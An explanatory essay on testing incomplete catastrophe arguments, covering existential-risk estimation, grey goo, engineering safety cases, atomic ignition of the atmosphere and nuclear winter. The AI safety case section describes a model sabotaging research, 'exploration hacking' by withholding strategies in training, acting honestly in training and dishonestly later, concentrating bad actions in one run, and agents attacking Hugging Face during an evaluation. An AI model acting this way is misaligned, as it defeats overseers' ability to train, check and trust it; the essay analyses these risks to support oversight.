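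An analyst can rank only the assumptions she has listed. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* distinguishes explicit assumptions, such as the number of people exposed, from tacit ones, such as a belief about how the system works. *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions* (Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen, 2020) offers a way to look for the tacit ones.

All these methods turn judgments into scores, so the scores depend on who is judging. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that a similar method for reviewing value-laden assumptions may give different results with different participants or a different facilitator.

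### How researchers have estimated existential risks

These methods rate the parts of an argument, but many researchers want a probability for the catastrophe itself. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed ten ways of estimating that probability. They collected 66 sources covering 13 kinds of hazard and rated each method on rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness to decision-makers and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could use it.

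No method did well on all four criteria. Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models, scored high on everything except accessibility, where it scored very low. Simple models that extrapolate from past events were highly accessible but scored low on everything else. For example, two groups estimated the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

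Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues accept that expert opinion can be useful, but found that few of the experts had used the available techniques for improving it. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet hardly any of the experts reported having had it. Researchers also kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed.

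Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of questioning experts. One is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and answer again. They also describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first the specialists disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then what such a disease would have to be like. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, on the grounds that public health services would always contain the disease. This was the missing premise, and other people could now check it.

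The ratings in the review are informal judgments. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) praised the review but added three points, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. First, the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how bad an event must be to count as one, and some studies set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation while others set it at extinction. Second, the methods that the review rated as giving better results tended to be harder to use. Third, an estimate matters only if it affects a decision. For example, an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however small the risk.

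In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a tradeoff between rigour and accessibility, but they thought the field could easily improve on both. Their review gives some support for this, since writing down one's reasoning and uncertainty takes little extra effort.

### A procedure for testing a sketch

The methods for rating premises can be combined into one procedure:

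1. State the conclusion so exactly that people could later tell whether it came true.
2. Write out the premises, including the unstated ones.
3. Mark each gap by its kind.
4. Rate the support for each premise.
5. Find the gap to which the conclusion is most sensitive.
6. Search for defeaters and for other routes to the conclusion.
7. Report a range, the strength of the knowledge behind it, and what would change it.

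Drexler's passage mostly describes what replicators *could* do, so its conclusion needs a date and a level of harm. A reasonable version is "By 2100, self-replicating machines will destroy at least half of the living matter on Earth." A reader who chose "will kill a million people" instead would be testing a different argument.

The argument needs five premises to reach this conclusion through an accident. People must learn how to make a machine that can feed on the biosphere, and somebody must build one. The machine must then escape, its descendants must be physically able to consume half of all living matter, and people must fail to stop them in time.

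Freitas later analyzed physical limits that bear on these premises, and Chris Phoenix and Drexler revised Drexler's account in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). The table classifies the main gap in each premise, as it stood in Drexler's original passage, using the five kinds of gap from the particle argument.

| Premise | Gap in 1986 | What later work added | Effect on the accident route |
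|---|---|---|---|
| People can make such a machine | Placeholders: "tough", "omnivorous" | A rough size and copying speed, but no working design | Little change |
| Somebody builds one | Unstated premise | Factories don't need one | Weaker |
| It escapes by accident | Unsupported premise | Such a machine would take long, deliberate effort to design | Weaker |
| Its descendants can consume half of all living matter | Unsupported premise | Enough carbon and energy exist, but heat and distance slow the process | Possible, but probably slower than "days" |
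| Nobody stops them | Unexamined alternative: detection and defence | Ways to detect and fight them, which nobody has built | Weaker if somebody builds the defences |

### Rating the support

Freitas's growth calculation at first makes the argument look stronger. The smallest replicator he thinks plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. The biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contains enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. Reaching that mass from a single replicator would take about 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each. Freitas gets just over two hours because he assumes unfinished copies help with the building.

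Spreading takes longer. Replicators that travel at the speed of the wind, about 10 metres per second, would need about 30 days to cover the Earth if they started from one place, but only six hours if they started from 10,000 evenly spaced places. An accident would normally start in one place, so distance limits accidents much more than planned attacks.

The heat from building replicators is usually a tighter limit. At 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators that grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. Faster growth would cause more warming and make them easier for satellites to detect. If the limit were an average Earth temperature of 27°C, they would have to slow down after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere, and converting the rest would take about seven months.

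The knowledge behind these figures is strong for how a planet sheds heat, at least moderate for the amount of carbon in living things, and weak for the speed and heat output of a machine that nobody has built. Freitas claims that such a machine is highly unlikely to arise by accident because it would have to be so complicated. His reason is sensible, but he also worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, so his reassurances deserve an independent check.

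*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* bears on whether anybody would build the machine. The assumption that industry would fill the world with replicators came naturally from early proposals for nanotechnology, which relied on tiny machines that copy themselves. Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. A desktop factory could make products from purified chemicals, and nothing in it would need to move about or feed on natural materials. Phoenix and Drexler still accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators.

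Drexler had a motive for reaching this conclusion too, since he complained that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and distracted people from more serious issues. But his argument from efficiency doesn't depend on his motives, and he had at least thought about his famous warning for a long time before withdrawing part of it.

### Finding the gap that matters most

An assumption in the physical analysis shows why a user should check how much a missing premise affects the conclusion before arguing about it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that simple calculations of growth tacitly treat replicators as immortal, when real machines would probably wear out. Suppose each replicator makes two copies, one after the other, and then breaks. The population would grow by about 62% in each cycle instead of 100%, and it would need about 157 cycles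 instead of 109. That adds less than an hour and a half to the three hours. Wear would save the biosphere only if replicators made, on average, no more than one working copy each before breaking.

The figure of 100 MJ per kilogram matters far more. Drexler had calculated that replicators might in theory release as little as 0.1 MJ. Freitas's formula gives these times for the last doubling, if the planet warms by about 4°C:

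| Heat released per kilogram | Time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 100 MJ | About 19 months |
| 10 MJ | About 2 months |
| 0.1 MJ | About 14 hours |

Aven's three questions fit this assumption well. It could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would eliminate most of the warning time. An error that large seems unlikely, because Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and he calculates that plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. An error of a factor of ten is more plausible. Even with perfect efficiency, replicators from a single accident would need about a month to spread around the world.

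All of this matters only if somebody builds a replicator that can live in the wild, so that is the premise to settle first for the conclusion about 2100.

### Searching for defeaters and other routes

One way to search for defeaters is to take each arrow on the map and ask what could be true alongside the premises and still block the next step. Another is to imagine that it is 2100, people have built replicators, and the biosphere is fine, and then to list the most likely explanations. Someone who expects the argument to fail should do this search, and someone who expects it to succeed should then look for defeaters of whatever the first person finds. Recording who searched and for how long helps others judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

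For grey goo, the main defeater is that replicators would give off heat, so people would detect and destroy them. This works only if somebody is watching and somebody has prepared a defence. Freitas proposed continuous infrared surveillance by satellite and a long research programme on countermeasures. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* concedes that the countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also mentions a complaint from the computer scientist Bill Joy about any such "nanoshield". In a 2000 *Wired* essay, Joy had argued that such a shield would itself be dangerous because it might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

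The conclusion could also come true in other ways. Freitas considers airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air. They could block out the sun in two days, not counting the time they need to spread. Instruments that detect a 1% dimming would give only about 3.5 hours' warning. He expects better dust monitors to detect the replicators much earlier, and he calculates that their growth would slow once they shaded one another, so that defenders could catch up. Still, 3.5 hours is much shorter than the 20 months given in his abstract, and a reader who remembered only that figure would miss this faster scenario.

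A deliberate attack is harder to rule out. Attackers could release replicators in thousands of places and let them multiply quietly up to a certain number. The replicators could then stop copying themselves and destroy living things, which takes far less material than turning the biosphere into machines. Freitas thinks defenders would have several advantages while the replicators were still multiplying, but only advance preparation would remain fully effective afterwards. He leaves a complete analysis to others. Phoenix and Drexler's point about efficient factories doesn't help rule out an attack, because an attacker isn't trying to run one.

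### Reporting the result

The ranges in this table are invented, but they show how a user could report the result. "Not stopped" means the replicators destroy half of all living matter.

| Claim | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds such a machine by 2100 | 1% | 20% |
| If so, one escapes by accident | 1% | 20% |
| After an accident, the replicators are not stopped | 1% | 30% |
| If somebody builds one, somebody releases it deliberately | 1% | 10% |
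| After a deliberate release, the replicators are not stopped | 10% | 50% |

The accident route contributes between 0.0001% and 1.2%, and the deliberate route between 0.001% and 1%. Together they give a range from about 0.001% to about 2%. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of ranges overstates the uncertainty, because several extreme values seldom occur together. They also praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for using separate terms for likelihood and for its authors' confidence. This report should likewise give the range as 0.001% to 2% and separately describe the knowledge behind it as weak.

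The top of this range is about 1,900 times the bottom. Establishing that the chance of anyone building the machine is 5% would cut that ratio to about 100, while establishing that the chance of an accidental escape is 5% would cut it only to about 850. With these figures, the most useful evidence would be about whether anyone will build a replicator that can live in the wild. A laboratory machine that copied itself from soil or leaves would raise the estimate a great deal. Decades of successful manufacturing without any such machine would lower it, though by less for the deliberate route.

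Two careful users could follow every step and still disagree. The computer scientist Hal Finney read Freitas's paper within weeks of its appearance and, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities. But he objected that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense" (quoted in Lorrey, 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*). He argued that the goo was bound to be detected at some point, and he found a faster, hotter version more plausible. Freitas's formula covers both versions. The disagreement is about which one a designer would choose, which physics can't settle.

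They could also disagree about whether governments will pay for surveillance against a machine that doesn't exist, and whether a defence made of nanomachines would be safer than no defence. A user who cares only about accidents could reasonably say the argument had mostly been answered by 2004, while one who worries about attackers could say its most important premise was still unfilled.

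## How do safety engineers use incomplete safety cases?

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write safety cases, which explain why they think a system is safe, so that other people can test the argument before anyone relies on the system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires only that the system be "safe enough to deploy in a given way". This standard is more realistic, but someone has to decide how safe is enough.

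A missing premise weakens an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. A gap in the argument that a machine will destroy the Earth gives us less reason to fear the machine, while a gap in its safety case, the argument that it is safe, gives us less reason to switch it on.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a standard notation for these diagrams. The main claim is at the top and splits into subclaims until each one rests on evidence. Ovals are claims, boxes are evidence, and parallelograms are the arguments that explain why the lower items justify the higher one.

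Suppose a company wants to show that passengers in its new lift won't fall. It claims that the cable will hold, and that the brakes will stop the car if the cable snaps. A strength test supports the first subclaim and a drop test supports the second. But passengers could still fall if the doors opened onto an empty shaft. CAE therefore requires a "side-claim" saying why the subclaims are enough, unless they logically imply the main claim. Here the side-claim would be that there is no other way to fall, and a reviewer who reads it may think of the doors.

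*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also uses red ovals for defeaters. One for the lift might be "the drop test used new brakes, and worn ones may slip". The sketch leaves a claim's evidence box blank where it has no evidence for that claim. Another notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), puts a small hollow diamond under any claim that nobody has developed yet. The blank box and the diamond both show openly that there is work left to do, as Craver wanted filler terms to do.

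Weaver, Despotou and colleagues explain in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured notation lets reviewers determine whether a complete set of evidence satisfies the requirements. But the diagram, like an argument map, can't show a gap nobody has thought of, such as the lift's doors.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He later told nuclear engineers in a speech that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) calls this a pure technical failure.

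BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and says that it missed the key dangers. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

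Thirty years without a fatal fire is weak evidence that the Nimrod had no dangerous fault. If a fault caused a fatal fire once in every 50 years of flying, on average, the chance of 30 years without one would still be e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55%. Wear can also make an old aircraft more dangerous than its early record suggests.

The assumption also made the list of hazards poor evidence of whether there were others, because people who are already sure of the conclusion have little reason to look hard for defeaters. Readers of the finished document would have had trouble noticing this, since a careless search can also produce a long list. An openly incomplete case at least shows readers where not to rely on it.

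### Why publish a sketch?

In 2024 AISI announced that it would work on "safety case sketches" for AI systems more advanced than any that existed, because it thought nobody could yet write full safety cases for them. The developer of a weak model can argue that it isn't able to cause a severe loss of control. Once a model is able to, the developer needs another argument, such as that the model won't do so. Every method for supporting such an argument depended on open scientific or engineering questions, so authors would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had done. Researchers also disagreed widely about the risks and the methods. AISI took this uncertainty and disagreement as a reason to start early, since people can criticise a published sketch and do the research it needs.

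AISI wants these sketches to be detailed even when the details take "significant guessing". It expects a detailed sketch of part of a safety case to be easier to check for flaws than a high-level argument, and more useful for improving a method or estimating its chance of success. For example, "staff will check the model's answers" gives critics little to examine. If the sketch says that staff will check one answer in ten, chosen at random, critics can point out that any single harmful answer has a 90% chance of going unchecked.

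AISI acknowledges that guessed details make a sketch less generally applicable than a template that leaves them open. A sketch that specifies the checks is less likely to describe what any real company will do, and the 90% objection doesn't apply to a company that checks every answer. So when a critic finds a flaw, readers still have to work out whether it is in the method or only in the guessed details. AISI expects a combination of sketches and templates to work best.

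### A sketch based on debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that uses an AI system, slightly better than people at AI research, to do its own research. The danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. A second copy, which can't run code, advises the staff and would need its own similar safety case.

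People may be unable to judge such research directly, so the company trains the system through debate. One player defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each claim is. A human, or a model that imitates human judgment, decides only the final sub-question, and both players are rewarded based on that decision. The company aims to make honesty the best strategy for both players.

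The argument that this makes the system safe has four main claims.

| Claim | What it assumes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both players close to their best strategies | The system hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned high rewards | A reliable way to check this |
| 2. Players using those strategies seldom give wrong answers | False arguments don't win by being too hard to refute, and judges have no serious systematic biases | A proof for a practical form of debate, and better data on judges' errors |
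| 3. Errors stay rare once the system is in use | The company can keep retraining the system before errors do much damage | Evidence that retraining is frequent enough, and a substitute for it where single errors are costly |
| 4. Errors that rare can't cause unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the system can't coordinate them across runs | A clear definition of an "action", and protection against subtle sabotage over a long period |

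The first claim could fail through "exploration hacking", in which the system never tries a winning counterargument because it would reveal something the system wants to hide. Training can't reinforce a counterargument that is never tried, so the system's scores level off as though it had found its best strategy. One proposed check is to freeze one player and keep training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap. They also say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main way for training to go wrong, so they leave that evidence box blank. If the first claim fails, the second doesn't help even if it is true, because it describes only players close to their best strategies.

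To support the second claim without knowing the right answers, they compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has each one judged at the end. This process is too large to run, but they expect it would give mostly true answers. A debate follows only one path, in the hope that skilled players will reach the same result, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better. This fails if a false argument has a flaw that neither player can find with the computing power available. A player might also change a word's meaning between subclaims, such as "dangerous" in the particle argument, and a judge who sees only the last step may miss the change.

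Experiments give the second claim limited support. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far that result hasn't held when the debaters had little or no extra information. If the claim is false, training may reward convincing falsehoods. Guaranteeing the first claim then wouldn't make the system safe, because a system that explores more strategies may find better ways to win with falsehoods.

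The other blank evidence box concerns whether small changes in the players' probability estimates could change a debate's result. This gap matters less for safety because, in the form of debate that Buhl and colleagues prefer, the system gives no answer when the result is unstable. A failure would therefore make the system less useful without making it dishonest.

If the third claim fails, the system may be honest during training and dishonest later. The company therefore continues to subject the system's answers and actions to debate, and retrains it on the results. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few errors can't do much damage before the next round of retraining. Where one error could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims both fail, so an estimate of their probabilities shouldn't treat the claims as independent.

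For the fourth claim, suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is about one in nine million. But a system trying to cause harm could behave perfectly for nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average. If the system can also carry a plan from one run to the next, even a limit on each run may not prevent sabotage.

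Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". If one of the claims failed, the system might still be safe, but the argument would no longer be a reason to think so. They suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. The sketch has already helped them decide what to study, and it formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda.

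Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI alignment diverge from established practice in safety-critical industries. One difference is that an aircraft engineer can inspect the aircraft, whereas for their debate sketch Buhl and colleagues had to invent the system, the company's procedures and much of the evidence.

### Defeaters and confidence scores

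Even after a developer has filled in every box, reviewers have to decide how confident to be in the whole case. In one approach, Assurance 2.0, they look for defeaters at each step and resolve them. For example, the lift company could test worn brakes. If the brakes hold, the test resolves the defeater. If they slip, the company can replace the brakes every two years and revise the argument to match. The case should state any remaining doubt and the reason for accepting it.

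Assurance 2.0 also allows some arithmetic. Slides from the security company NCC Group (2024) mention a "conservative sum of doubts", which works like Adams's bound. If each of the four claims in the debate sketch carried 20% doubt, the bound would be 80%, which guarantees very little. According to the slides, such figures are meant to explore assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". An evaluator still has to sign a statement judging the system adequately safe.

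Other methods calculate a confidence score for the conclusion from scores for parts of the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such proposals for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible results, according to slides by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017). They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually shown one example with a plausible-looking answer, without testing their methods in controlled experiments or on historical cases.

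For example, suppose a method averages the scores of all the subclaims. A case with one weak subclaim at 0.2 and one certain subclaim at 1 scores 0.6. If the author splits the certain subclaim into four, each still certain, the average rises to 0.84, although nobody has learned anything. The sum of doubts avoids this mistake because it is 0.8 before and after the split.

The Nimrod's engineers could have resolved every defeater and scored every hazard in their document and still missed the hot pipe. AISI therefore wants safety cases to include searches for evidence that the system is unsafe, and reasons to trust those searches. For example, if testers find nothing wrong, the developer should show that the testers were capable and had an incentive to find problems.

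### Safety cases for training

Developers have usually discussed completing safety cases before they release a system, but a system can do harm while it is still in training or testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

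*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes the procedure. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the affected runs at once. These rules treat the argument as defeasible even after the leaders have approved it. Assigning somebody to doubt the conclusion could also have helped with the Nimrod.

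The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass before advancing to the next stage.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. This would make the developer fill the gaps, but the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories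 and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

Everyone who reviews a safety case under the September rules works for OpenAI, including the author of the dissent report. Outsiders have begun to examine some of the same questions. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to assess its models and safeguards, "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months. They would investigate whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests could bring out such behaviour, whether models had attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning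 behind an attempt could be detected.

The answer to Apollo's third question depends heavily on the answer to the fourth. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% credence that a model has attempted subversion, then finds no sign of an attempt. Her credence should fall to about 2% if the company's monitoring would have caught 90% of attempts, but only to about 18% if it would have caught 10%.

The assessors also depend on OpenAI for access and permission to publish. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR, another of the four, said in October that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from a pilot assessment. Under the terms Apollo described, OpenAI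 may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A redaction marked this way works like a blank evidence box, because readers know which conclusion rests on evidence they can't see.

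## What happened when earlier catastrophe arguments were filled in?

Scientists have tried to fill in the missing premises of a few famous arguments about global catastrophe, with very different results. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere mostly went away after physicists did the calculation. Forecasts of nuclear winter have alternated between milder and harsher for four decades. The warning about mirror life dates only from December 2024, and nobody has yet settled its most uncertain premise.

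### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. His argument had four steps:

1. The bomb heats the air around it to a temperature never before reached on Earth.
2. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse.
3. Fusion releases energy.
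4. That energy heats the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and so on around the world.

Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe stayed behind and did some calculations. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls finding the fusion of nitrogen "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe had also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation.

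The important gap was in the fourth step. Very hot air also loses energy, mainly as radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The burning can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody could compare the two rates with confidence because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

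In 1946 Teller himself helped to fill the gap, in a secret report with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They lacked the missing measurement, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, that every fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy, and that all of this energy stayed where it could heat the air. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

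The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb could heat the air to anything like that temperature. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because the fast particles from fusion would escape a small one before transferring their energy to the air.

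Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 100 billion degrees would take the energy from the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel, even if all that energy went into the air. They expected at most 1% of the energy to go into the air, which raises the requirement to more than 100,000 tonnes. The first test bomb split about one kilogram of plutonium, roughly one hundred-millionth of that amount.

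A threefold error, like the one in the yield of the Castle Bravo test, would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 but made almost no difference to the margin of 100 million. Neither margin covers a process that the three men hadn't thought of. They looked for additional processes, such as hydrogen fusing with nitrogen, and found that these added little. They also acknowledged a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

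The report came a year after the first test, so the decision to go ahead relied on earlier, rougher calculations. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team should have studied the problem independently, and that a "red team" should have made the best case for stopping.

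A well-known figure for the risk is doubtful. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than three in a million. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million. Bethe later said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance.

Bethe's 1946 article made a separate argument based on stars. Their centres are about twenty times hotter than the air near a bomb and contain the same common elements, yet those elements take millions or billions of years to burn. He granted that this evidence was only supplementary, since astronomers calculate the temperatures inside stars from theory. He called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins" but wanted a new check before anyone tested an improved bomb.

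In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which the 1946 report had had to assume. They fused less readily than the report had assumed, according to Wiescher and Langanke. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurement was needed, which made it harder for them to favour a reassuring answer.

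In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood asked what it would take to ignite the Earth. They ruled out igniting the atmosphere. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. This kind of answer is more useful than "impossible" because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

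### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires in a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The argument they started also has a simple outline. Bombs set cities on fire, soot from the fires rises above the rain that would wash it out, the soot blocks sunlight, and crops fail in countries that were not bombed.

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan quantified this in *Science* in December 1983. In their model, wars of several thousand megatons reduced average daylight to a few per cent of normal and lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, if aimed at cities, could cause months of freezing temperatures in summer. They described their results as necessarily imprecise. In the same issue, a group of biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

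The 1983 nuclear winter model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds and no oceans to warm the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider filled in this gap with a three-dimensional model that had both, and the conclusion became milder. Heat from the sea kept the continents warmer and rain removed some of the smoke early, so the result was more like autumn than winter. They thought the worst global outcomes very improbable but still expected serious harm to farming.

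Filling in the next gap made the predicted cooling more severe again. In 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a climate model that reached much higher into the atmosphere and could simulate a full decade. In the model, sunlight warmed the smoke, which rose above the weather and stayed there for years. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still down by 4°C ten years later. In a related study, a simulated war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs produced 5 million tonnes of smoke and cooled the planet by about 1.25°C.

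A 2019 study by Coupe and colleagues repeated the exercise for a war between the United States and Russia. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes it as a replay of the 1983 paper with modern climate models. Two models given the same 150 million tonnes of smoke both produced a nuclear winter. This is good evidence about what that much smoke would do at that height, but the smoke was an assumed input in both models.

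In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere of their own climate model and got much the same cooling as Robock. When they simulated the fires as well, however, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulated fire had too little fuel and ran for too short a time to represent a burning city. In 2020, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led by Benjamin Wagman found that the result depended heavily on fuel, because only the more intense fires sent enough smoke high enough to affect the climate for years.

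An invented example shows how much this premise can change the result. Suppose 100 fires each burn 10 square kilometres of a dense city, with 100 kg of fuel on every square metre, and 2% of the fuel becomes soot. The fires make 2 million tonnes of soot, and if 80% of it gets above the rain, 1.6 million tonnes are left to block the sun. Now suppose there is only a tenth as much fuel. The fires make 200,000 tonnes of soot, but they are also weaker, so perhaps only 5% of it, or 10,000 tonnes, gets above the rain. Changing the fuel premise by a factor of ten changes the result by a factor of 160, because the amount of soot and the height it reaches both depend on the fuel.

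Real fires have tested parts of the argument. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some of the nuclear winter scientists warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might affect the climate well beyond the region. The wells burned for months, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere. However, satellite data cited by Schiff show that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose far into the stratosphere after sunlight had warmed it, so smoke can lift itself once it is high enough. These fires don't establish how much smoke from a burning city would get that far, because neither oil wells nor forests are a close match for a modern city.

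Both sides also have commitments that could influence their conclusions. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and Robock and Toon campaign against them. Robock and Toon's book *Earth in Flames* (Robock, 2025) still warns of nuclear winter more than forty years after Toon's first paper on it.

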